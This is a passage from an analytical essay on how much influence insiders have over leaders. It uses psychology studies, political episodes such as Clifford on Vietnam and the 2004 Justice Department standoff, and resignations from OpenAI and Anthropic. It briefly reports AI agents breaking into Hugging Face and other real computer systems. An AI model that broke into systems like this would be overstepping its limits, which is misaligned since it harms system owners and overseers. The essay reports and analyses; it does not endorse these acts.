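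This evidence deserves some weight, but a minister considering an arms sale is not much like a student asked to lend a phone. The student gives up a minute, while a minister who refuses the sale may lose a contract and quarrel with the treasury. The minister also has years of practice at saying no.

The effect also depends on how people ask. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire. Students who asked in person expected about five to agree, and seven did. Students who asked by email expected between five and six to agree, but on average only 0.2 did. In a second study the emails did better, though still worse than their senders expected. The senders hadn't realised how suspicious an email from a stranger looks. The minister knows his official, so her memos should do better than a stranger's emails, but she would be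 unwise to assume that they persuade him as well as she would in person.

### When each error is likely

Both sets of findings can be true because Bohns measures whether one person agrees to a direct request, while the overclaiming studies measure the share people claim in something that several people produced. An official may expect four of ten colleagues to sign her letter of protest, get seven, and then greatly overrate what the letter achieved.

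The number of people involved also matters. A stranger with a phone hears from one person, while a minister hears from generals, exporters, party colleagues and his own advisers. Bohns and Flynn expect people to overestimate their influence when many others are trying to influence the same person. They expect the same when people compare themselves with others. They suggest that a manager will be too modest about whether he can turn round a poor employee, but too confident that he would do it better than the average manager. The replacement argument relies on this kind of comparison, between the insider and her successor.

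Bohns and Flynn also think that people overrate the influence of rewards and punishments and underrate that of social pressure. In the library experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”*, offering strangers a dollar didn't affect whether they agreed, though it made the people asking more confident. A threat to resign is a kind of punishment, so an insider might overrate its effect and underrate what she could get by asking the minister directly, in front of people whose respect he wants.

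Visible results also help people judge their influence more accurately. The handgrip teams had a counter and overclaimed only a little. Someone who asks to borrow a phone gets an answer in seconds, but an official may wait a year for a decision and then not know what caused it.

An insider can also make both errors at once. She may overrate her influence on the minister, who hears from everybody, and underrate her influence on the junior officials who work for her. If she asks one of them to process a doubtful licence, he may find it as hard to refuse as the strangers in the library did, and she will think he agreed because he had no objection. In the formula for the net effect of staying, she then overestimates the good she does and underestimates the harm, and both mistakes make her more inclined to stay.

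### Why experience doesn't put it right

An official with ten years in a ministry can still overestimate her influence. Her record of wins can't show what would have happened without her. Her superiors' reactions can't either, because her superiors have reasons to praise an objector whether or not she changed their minds.

Some of those reasons are good. A sensible minister wants his staff to keep warning him, and he knows they will stop if he responds rudely. Others are less admirable. Ciulla, in *Leadership and the Problem of Bogus Empowerment*, argues that American business leaders like the language of empowerment because they need to keep control without openly offending democratic ideals. A minister may thank his fiercest internal critic for the same reason.

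Suppose he thanks her after 90 per cent of the objections that change his decision and 80 per cent of those that don't. If 4 per cent of her objections change his decision, his thanks should raise her estimate of the chance that this one did to only about 4.5 per cent. Most people would feel more encouraged than that increase justifies.

Knowing about these biases may not help an insider much either. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people see biases much more readily in others than in themselves, whether the others were classmates, fellow travellers at an airport or the average American. An insider who reads about these biases could therefore recognise them in several colleagues but miss them in herself.

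### The missing measurements

Almost all of these findings come from laboratories or from small requests to strangers. Nobody in the experiments had spent years in a job they had doubts about. Bohns and Flynn note that there is little research on how aware people are of their influence at work. Studies that directly compare insiders' estimates of their influence with what their objections changed are rare or missing.

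A ministry could in principle test whether its officials overrate their influence. Before each decision, officials who object to a licence would write down how likely they think the minister is to refuse it with their objection and without it. The ministry would then pass on their objections in 500 of 1,000 cases, chosen at random, and withhold them in the rest. Suppose the officials predict that objecting raises the chance of refusal from 6 per cent to 30, but the minister refuses 6 per cent of licences when objections are withheld and 10 per cent when they are passed on. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect would be between about 1 and 7 percentage points, well below the 24 the officials predicted.

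## When has pressure from inside changed a decision?

No ministry or company seems to have run a trial that randomly withheld its officials' objections, so the evidence that insiders can change decisions comes from single cases. The best ones show what the leader was about to do before the insiders acted. The clearest is a threat of mass resignation at the US Justice Department in 2004. The others are a defence secretary's campaign against the Vietnam War in 1968 and two episodes at OpenAI, where it is harder to separate the insiders' influence from other pressures in the same direction.

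### Clifford and the turn on Vietnam

Clark Clifford, a lawyer who had been Lyndon Johnson's friend for 20 years, replaced Robert McNamara as defence secretary on 1 March 1968. A month earlier, around the Tet holiday, communist forces had attacked cities across South Vietnam, and the military now wanted 206,000 more troops. Johnson asked Clifford to lead a task force on the request.

In Vietnam: Television History's *Interview with Clark M. Clifford* (1981), Clifford said he still believed in the war when he arrived. He then spent three days questioning the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They couldn't tell him how long the war would take or whether 206,000 men would be enough, and their only plan was to wear the enemy down. He decided the war could not be won. Clifford was much like the imagined newcomer who tests whether a job is worth taking, since he had rank and access but had not run the war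 himself.

Because the decision was Johnson's, Clifford looked for allies. He described a group of officials who secretly asked about each colleague, "is he with us?" One was Harry McPherson, who worked on Johnson's speeches. Clifford also noticed that Tet had shaken some of the "Wise Men", senior former officials whom Johnson consulted, and he supported calling them together in late March. By his account, most of them had turned against the war. According to *“Wise Men” advise President Johnson to negotiate peace in Vietnam* (HISTORY.com, 2009), the group included George Ball, so he was now giving his old advice alongside other senior figures who agreed with him.

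On 28 March Clifford attacked the draft of a speech Johnson was to give three days later, and McPherson helped write a milder one. By Clifford's account, the subject of the first sentence changed from war to peace. On 31 March Johnson announced that he was limiting the bombing of the North, offered talks, and promised only 13,500 more troops. He also said that he would not run for re-election, which Clifford had not expected.

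Documents from 1968 make Clifford's part look smaller. He remembered his task force telling Johnson not to send the troops and to begin finding a way out. Ginsburgh (1968), a history of the speech by a general on the National Security Council staff, records that the task force advised only delaying a decision on the full number, and that on 15 March Clifford was still presenting a plan to call up 85,000 men. Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed the partial bombing halt, the best-known measure in the speech. Clifford said he had been "unalterably opposed to it in that form", because he thought it piecemeal and suspected that some of its supporters expected it to fail.

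Ginsburgh also traces the speech to ideas that Johnson considered on 31 January, before Clifford took office. That is less convincing, because those ideas covered reservists, military aid, taxes and the dollar, but not bombing or talks. Ginsburgh was also writing for Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, who had argued the other side. But he admitted that he didn't know how much the Wise Men had influenced Johnson, or whether Johnson was already planning a peace move when McPherson suggested one.

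Comparing Clifford with McNamara is probably the best way to judge how much Clifford mattered. In 1967 McNamara recommended freezing troop levels, ending the bombing of the North and handing the ground war to the South Vietnamese, and Johnson rejected this outright, according to *This Day In History*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Clark M. Clifford* puts Clifford's eventual position close to McNamara's last one. Johnson therefore heard similar advice from two defence secretaries within about a year, and changed course only after Tet.

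By then Johnson was also under other pressures. Sending 206,000 men would have meant calling up reservists and spending billions during a run on the dollar, and he faced challengers in his own party. Clifford listed most of these pressures himself. He also had advantages that McNamara lacked, including organised allies and a reputation as a supporter of the war. Tet was probably the main reason Johnson became willing to change course, and Clifford's group influenced how far he went and what he said.

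### The Justice Department in 2004

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised a secret programme to collect communications without warrants. He renewed it every few weeks, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in late 2003, concluded that part of the programme had no sound legal basis. When the programme came up for renewal in March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify it.

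In 2007, Comey told the Senate Judiciary Committee what happened next. On the evening of 10 March, two of Bush's senior aides went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to overrule his deputy. Comey and Goldsmith got there first. Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow, explained the legal objections, and told the aides that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the Justice Department's.

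Comey then wrote a resignation letter. According to him and to Goldsmith's memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), Robert Mueller, then the FBI director, and much of the department's leadership were ready to leave as well. Ashcroft's chief of staff asked Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with him. On 12 March Bush met Comey and Mueller separately and agreed to the changes the department wanted.

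The order of events makes this strong evidence. Bush knew about the legal objection when he renewed the programme, so the argument alone had failed. He gave way after he learned of the resignations. Leaders rarely confirm what changed their minds, but Bush does in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010). He writes that he thought of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the heads of the Justice Department left rather than carry out Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

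The confrontation had a modest practical result. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the government stopped collecting internet records in bulk in March 2004 and resumed that July under an order from a secret surveillance court, which gave a judge some supervision of the programme. This was roughly what the officials wanted, since they had objected to the programme's legal basis and not to surveillance as such.

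### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024, although the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He still had to protect confidential information but, unlike those who signed, he was free to describe the agreement.

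Vox reported the terms on 17 May, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems had resigned. Staff who had expected to keep their shares learned that they would face the same terms when they left, and they wanted an explanation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week OpenAI had promised not to do so, dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

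The speed of the retreat is good evidence that exposure caused it, but the staff anger and the bad press came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Kokotajlo's refusal made the exposure much easier, though he was leaving the company when he refused. OpenAI also lost little by conceding, because it gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, and keeping the threat would have made future recruits nervous about their pay.

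### OpenAI's politics in 2026

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, Axios, 2 October 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers had gained unusual influence over OpenAI and its rivals. Few people can do their work, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

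This is partly a case of people estimating their own influence, which they may overestimate. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's positions ultimately came from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it was advancing. The company has its own reason to say this, because management doesn't want to look as if it takes orders from staff. People outside the company gave some support to the researchers' version. An investor in OpenAI said that AI companies had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. But Curi adds that executives were also adapting to a public backlash and to safety incidents. If some regulation was coming anyway, they had good reason to support bills they could help write.

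The report's other example is a donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. The fund said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026. Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to give more, and that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the fund had become for them (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

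Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits employees, and the message to staff is decent evidence for that, because Brockman wrote it privately and named their discomfort as a concern. But the fund had expected the money by the end of March, so it was already late by June, when the internal arguments that reporters obtained were written. Customers were angry too. Organisers of a boycott said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), which also mentions his $25 million gift to a fund supporting Trump. A rival political fund to which OpenAI employees had promised more than $200,000 attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside the company.

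Even if staff were entirely responsible for stopping the donation, stopping it may have had little effect on the elections. Leading the Future had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz alone.

The day before the Axios report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or its investigation.

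In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs, and write that the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if the colleagues were afraid, the dismissals reduced the staff's influence, whatever the reason for them.

### What the successes share

Five conditions recur in these cases, though none of the cases clearly has all of them.

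| Condition | Clifford, 1968 | Justice Department, 2004 | Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI's politics, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Few | Some; hard to replace a whole leadership at once | Yes | Yes |
| Joint action | A group of officials | Yes | Yes, among staff | Yes |
| Threat to leave | None known | Explicit | Implied; one man had already left | Mostly implied |
| Control over a step | The troop review and a hand in the speech | The legal certification | Freedom to reveal the terms | None over Brockman's own money |
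| Outside pressure | Very strong | None yet; the programme was secret | Strong | Strong |

Scarce skills give insiders influence only if the company's leaders badly want what those skills produce. The two heads of OpenAI's team for controlling future systems were among the most respected researchers in the field, and the company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. A member of the team said that OpenAI often refused requests for a fraction of that. When the two heads resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team. Their expertise was at least as rare as that of OpenAI's product builders, but the company could keep releasing products without it.

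Joint action worked at OpenAI in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) reports that hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and that he was back within days. This shows how much power the staff had together, though they used it to restore their chief executive rather than to restrain him. Even a large group can fail if the leader can find support elsewhere. Labour's rebels over Iraq lost in March 2003 because Conservative votes carried Tony Blair through, whereas OpenAI had no comparable substitute for several hundred researchers.

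A threat to resign is most effective just before the leader needs the person making it. Clare Short gave up most of her leverage by staying through the vote on Iraq. Comey's later experience, in the spring of 2005, is an even closer test. He objected to a Justice Department opinion that allowed interrogators to combine several harsh methods, and he lost. He had already announced that he was leaving, so he could no longer threaten to resign, and Ashcroft and Goldsmith had gone.

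Control over a step is weaker than it looks if someone else can perform the step. The Justice Department's signature seemed essential in 2004 until the White House used someone else's. Comey's refusal still mattered because it forced Bush to go ahead openly against his own lawyers, but Bush stopped only because of the threatened resignations. Korbak was in a similar position, since he was the link between OpenAI and METR and OpenAI could remove him from that role. George Ball had less to withhold in 1965, because Johnson could send troops without his signature.

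Outside pressure is the hardest condition to interpret, because it makes success more likely but makes it less clear that the insider caused it. Suppose a president has a 2 per cent chance of changing course without the insider and a 4 per cent chance with him. After a disaster, those chances rise to 50 and 65 per cent. The insider now adds 15 percentage points instead of 2, so a crisis is a very good time for him to push, but he will also be tempted to take credit for all 65.

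The secret dispute of 2004 shows that insiders can change a decision without pressure from outside, though Bush knew what mass resignations would look like in an election year. Outside pressure doesn't guarantee a change either. About a month before Robin Cook resigned, one of the largest protest marches in British history went through London, and Britain still invaded Iraq.

The most important condition is probably that the leader would soon suffer for refusing the insiders. Insiders can bring this about with scarce skills, allies or a well-timed threat. Arguing that the policy will go badly in five years usually does not have this effect, even when they are right.

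### Can insiders who would never leave still bargain?

Suppose a concession would cost a company £10 million, and losing a certain researcher would cost it £30 million. If her managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that she will leave over the issue, their expected loss from refusing her is £6 million, and they will refuse. At 40 per cent the expected loss is £12 million, and they should give way. If nine equally valuable colleagues would leave with her, losing all ten would cost £300 million, and even a 4 per cent chance is enough to justify the concession.

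An insider gains no bargaining power from the possibility of resigning if her managers are sure she will stay. This is true however talented she is, and even if she would in fact resign. Ball gave up this power in July 1965 by assuring Johnson of his support in advance.

Money affects how believable a threat to quit is. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of the most elite researchers, and these make it cheaper to leave. OpenAI's old exit terms made it more expensive, because anyone who wanted to leave and speak freely had to be willing to lose their shares.

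Someone who would never resign can still refuse a particular task. Her employer must then drop the demand, give the work to someone else or dismiss her. Refusing can give an official considerable leverage if the law requires her signature, but an engineer has little if a colleague can quickly do the work instead. Whoever refuses must also be willing to risk dismissal, because an insider who won't risk it and won't resign has almost nothing to bargain with.

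An insider may still be able to persuade a leader without threatening to resign. There is no sign in Clifford's account that he made such a threat. Johnson took him seriously partly because they were old friends and because Johnson had expected him to support the war, so Johnson learned something from Clifford's change of mind that he would not have learned from another speech by Ball. But this kind of persuasion depends on the leader being open to it, and the leader can stop listening without consequence.

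Resigning can also protect a decision that an insider has already changed. In June 2004 Goldsmith withdrew an earlier legal opinion that had permitted brutal interrogations, and he submitted his resignation at the same time. If the White House had reinstated the opinion at once, he would have appeared to have quit in protest. The tactic mainly delayed a reversal, because the department approved the same kinds of methods again in 2005, over Comey's objections.

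## What do people who left AI companies say about the influence they had?

Researchers who resign from AI companies over safety often say that leaders heard them out but changed little, or that they got much of what they wanted but still came to think the company was heading the wrong way. They seldom complain that nobody listened. Their accounts are valuable because people still at these companies can rarely say in public what they asked for and failed to get. But the researchers who left, like the officials who wrote about Vietnam, are explaining a decision they have already made.

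### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power, which was a serious commitment because, as Lawfare notes, computing is the company's main expense.

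Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

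The team therefore received at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. The promise ran over four years and covered only computing power that the company had already secured, which gave it some leeway, but it dissolved the team after ten months and so could not make up the shortfall later. Lawfare suggests that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risks seriously. Another explanation may be that every team wanted more computing power than the company had, and that teams with products to sell got priority. Either way, Leike had little influence over the resource his research most depended on.

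He may still have had some counterfactual influence, since without him and Sutskever OpenAI might never have had such a team. He was also better placed than most insiders to notice that he was losing, because it is easy to see the shortfall when someone promised 20 per cent gets 2. An adviser whose boss promises her "a real say" can go on believing that she has one even when she doesn't.

*The New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, the work of preventing AI from wiping out humanity. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Sam Altman said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

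Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, won a concession there that Microsoft turned out to be able to veto. He wanted OpenAI's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and help it if the rival came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can). The clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that it gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger. If he had missed the veto, he could sincerely have counted the clause as proof of his influence. This account comes from Amodei's own notes. He now runs OpenAI's chief rival, but he took the notes while he still worked at OpenAI.

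### Leaders who agreed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, tried to change the company from the inside between 2022 and 2024. In an interview that 不懂经 retells, he says its leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns and saying they agreed, but then did nothing.

George Ball knew when he had lost, because his colleagues argued against him in front of the president. An insider whose boss agrees with her but doesn't act has a harder time recognizing that she lost. Her boss never rejected her argument, so she has to notice for herself, perhaps months later, that no action followed.

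Kokotajlo had a specific plan against which to judge OpenAI's conduct. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that in 2022 Kokotajlo expected AI companies to test for long-term dangers and make voluntary commitments about how to respond to them. Legislators could then use the results as a template. He called OpenAI's opposition to a California safety bill in 2024 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was "crucial". This is much like the agreement Kokotajlo had described.

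Some leaders may do nothing about a warning because they think it is wrong, but by Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI's leaders told him the fear that AI threatens humanity was justified. They could have told him it was overhyped, as several eminent researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta, thought in 2024.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that he had "probably made a positive difference", and that he did not regret joining OpenAI but wished he had left sooner. He had been thinking about leaving since before the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, at least five months before he did. These statements can all be true if he influenced colleagues more than leaders, or if his first year was more useful than his last.

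Kokotajlo said that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI were still there. He thought the others had left without coordinating, "just people sort of individually giving up". Threatening to leave together might have given these 14 or so specialists some bargaining power, as it had for the staff who brought Altman back, but they lost most of it by leaving one at a time.

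### Brundage's case for working outside

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had been head of policy research and then senior adviser on the company's readiness for more powerful AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting OpenAI's programme of testing by outsiders and producing the company's first few system cards, the reports that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

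He gives three reasons for leaving. First, he had no time for research he thought important, and the company's limits on what he could publish, which he had helped write, had become too much for him. Second, he wanted to be less biased. Third, he had done much of what he set out to do, having already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to fix.

Nothing Brundage wrote suggests that he was hiding a grievance, though a sceptic might read the last reason as a polite way of saying that they hadn't fixed it. He writes that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company is ready for such AI, and he doesn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, which resembles Kokotajlo's account of the leaders. But Brundage distinguishes being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, and he thought new board members were a step in the right direction. OpenAI also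 offered to support his work outside the company.

He says it is "difficult to be impartial about an organization" that one belongs to, and that his own analysis had surely suffered despite his efforts. His job had also made him less persuasive, because when people in the industry say that AI is advancing quickly and governments must hurry, others often dismiss it as hype. An insider can thus have influence with her executives but lose it with legislators, and the loss is easy to overlook because she meets the executives every day.

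Brundage still encouraged most people to work at OpenAI if they could, especially on safety and security, but he thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere. In his parting message he told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. That agrees with Vanessa Bohns's finding that people underestimate how readily others will do what they ask, although a senior adviser may face fewer downsides than most. Brundage later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies' testing and safeguards.

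### Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 after two years at the company. In his letter to colleagues, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote, "I've achieved what I wanted to here." He listed research into why AI models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use.

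Sharma's work on defences against bioterrorism is better evidence of influence than most insiders can offer, because it is a definite contribution. He helped to develop the defences and put them into Anthropic's products. He could do this without changing anybody's mind about whether to build AI, even if his superiors ignored his advice on everything else. Somebody else at Anthropic might have done the same work if he hadn't.

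He also writes in the letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen it in himself, in society, and at Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He names no decision in which the company gave way to these pressures, so outsiders can only guess what he meant, though his colleagues may know. His reasons for leaving were partly personal too, as he wanted to write and was considering a poetry degree.

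In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in *The New York Times* because the company was introducing ads to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig worried that these promises would not last, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules".

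She was making a prediction, which could be right even if OpenAI was keeping every promise when she left. By the same reasoning, an insider who counts a new rule as her achievement should give herself less credit for it if the company will earn more by breaking it next year.

### Robinson's twelve reports

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He left after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

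Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture and did not think another rule would fix it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that the company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he thought were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

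*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as people who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But they were rushing from one launch to the next and, by 不懂经's account, had little time even to consider a fundamental change. People this busy can easily overrate their influence without much wishful thinking. Each report they finish gives them a reason to feel useful, but they may never have time to ask whether a launch would have gone differently without them.

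Robinson's testimony deserves more weight than usual because he plays down the value of his own work, even though someone who writes rules for a living has good reason to believe that rules matter most. But some evidence from the same week points the other way. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. If the framework Robinson drafted contributed to that decision, he may have had more influence than his essay suggests.

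OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These statements do not contradict what Robinson said about the pace of launches.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, left in July and spoke up in October about the company's dismissal of three safety researchers. He wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step, though he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked. His statement, as quoted by 凤凰网, is about how the researchers were treated, not about his own influence.

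### Coxon and the comfort of being close

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any of the others. In his post, reprinted in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

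Coxon's account is nonetheless weak evidence of what insiders can change, because he had not spent long trying to change anything. For three years he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which made the systems more capable. He told *New York Magazine* that at first it felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the strategy to others. He had been at Anthropic for four months when he decided to leave. A conversation with its head of research about the coming year's plans persuaded him. Some of those present no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time.

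He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen his former employer, Anthropic, compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do later. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, but Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

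As 不懂经 retells it, Coxon said that working at a lab is one way of coping with a feeling of powerlessness. He said those who stay can at least watch the next model being trained and feel part of it, which makes them feel a little safer.

Salary and status are the obvious motives for believing that one's job does good, and Coxon describes a third, fear. A researcher who thinks AI may kill her family strongly wants to believe that she can do something about it, and working near the people in charge makes that easier to believe. If this is common, the most frightened insiders would be among the most likely to overrate their influence, and greed would not explain why. This is only one man's remark, though, and he had worked on making models stronger rather than safer.

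Leaving takes that comfort away. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him.

An insider could ask herself whether she would still want to be there if she knew she couldn't change anything. If so, she is staying partly for the comfort of watching what happens. That is an understandable reason, but like the pleasure of working with friends, it benefits her rather than the people at risk.

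### People who agreed with Coxon and stayed

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed parts of his warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

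Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Both men criticised the state of their own field under their own names, which is voice in Hirschman's sense, rather than saving their influence for later as Thomson's colleagues did. Neither can fairly be accused of playing down the danger to feel better about his job. But someone can be candid about the danger and still be mistaken about how much they reduce it, and the statements Nolan quotes provide little evidence about whether either man was.

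Their case for staying may not depend on persuading anyone. A researcher who finds a reliable way to align AI systems would have enormous influence even if executives ignored her views on everything else. She needs computing power and access to the strongest models, and Leike's experience shows how a company can withhold computing power. Whether researchers are likely to find such a method in time is a technical question, and Hubinger himself sounded unsure about it.

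A critic could add that outspoken employees make Anthropic look honest, and that this credibility helps it race. That is possible, but these employees said the company had no plan for its central problem, which is bad publicity, especially shortly before a planned sale of shares to the public.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 people still working at AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response. The letter wasn't the only reason, since the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into real computer systems. And OpenAI said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

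Senior managers had doubts too. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. In the same month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky. According to Nolan, Pachocki favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, though he argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI. Constantin reports that by early October Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan.

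People who leave and people who stay therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about what a worried person can do from inside a company. Similarly, 不懂经 says that most of those who left had known of the risks when they joined but lost trust in the companies. Some people leave without losing that trust. Joe Benton, for example, praised Anthropic when he left it for METR, an outside evaluator.

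### Sorting the accounts

Five of those who left gave enough detail about their work to compare.

| Person | Work | What they got | What they didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Co-led Superalignment at OpenAI | A team and a public promise | Most of the promised computing power |
| Kokotajlo | Governance research at OpenAI | A hearing, and leaders who said they agreed | Action |
| Brundage | Led policy research at OpenAI | Outside testing and early system cards | Freedom to publish all he wanted |
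| Sharma | Safeguards at Anthropic | Working defences against bioterrorism | A company whose values held under pressure |
| Robinson | Led safety reports at OpenAI | A safety framework and 12 reports | Enough time and care between launches |

Leike and Kokotajlo say they lacked influence over what they cared about most. Brundage changed how OpenAI tested and described its models, which was minor compared with whether the company was ready to build them, though he might disagree. Sharma had real influence and came to doubt whether the organisation could live up to its values. Robinson's case is similar to Brundage's if his framework mainly produced paperwork, and to Sharma's if the framework can stop a launch.

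Sharma and Robinson's position is confusing, because a company's bad direction is not in itself a reason to leave. Suppose a company will do 100 units of harm without a certain researcher and 95 with her, so her staying prevents 5. By the formula for the net effect of staying, she should leave only if the harm she adds and the credibility she lends the company together exceed 5 units, or if she could prevent more than 5 somewhere else.

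The people who left answered this differently. Coxon's work made the models stronger, so his staying plausibly added to the harm. Brundage thought he could do more good outside, which can be a sound reason to leave even for an insider with considerable influence. That reason also explains how Kokotajlo could believe both that he had made a positive difference and that he had stayed too long. Others may have been unwilling to take part, whatever the net effect of staying. Jonathan Glover was wary of that principle, but people who hold it are not deceiving themselves about their influence.

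### Whose accounts are missing

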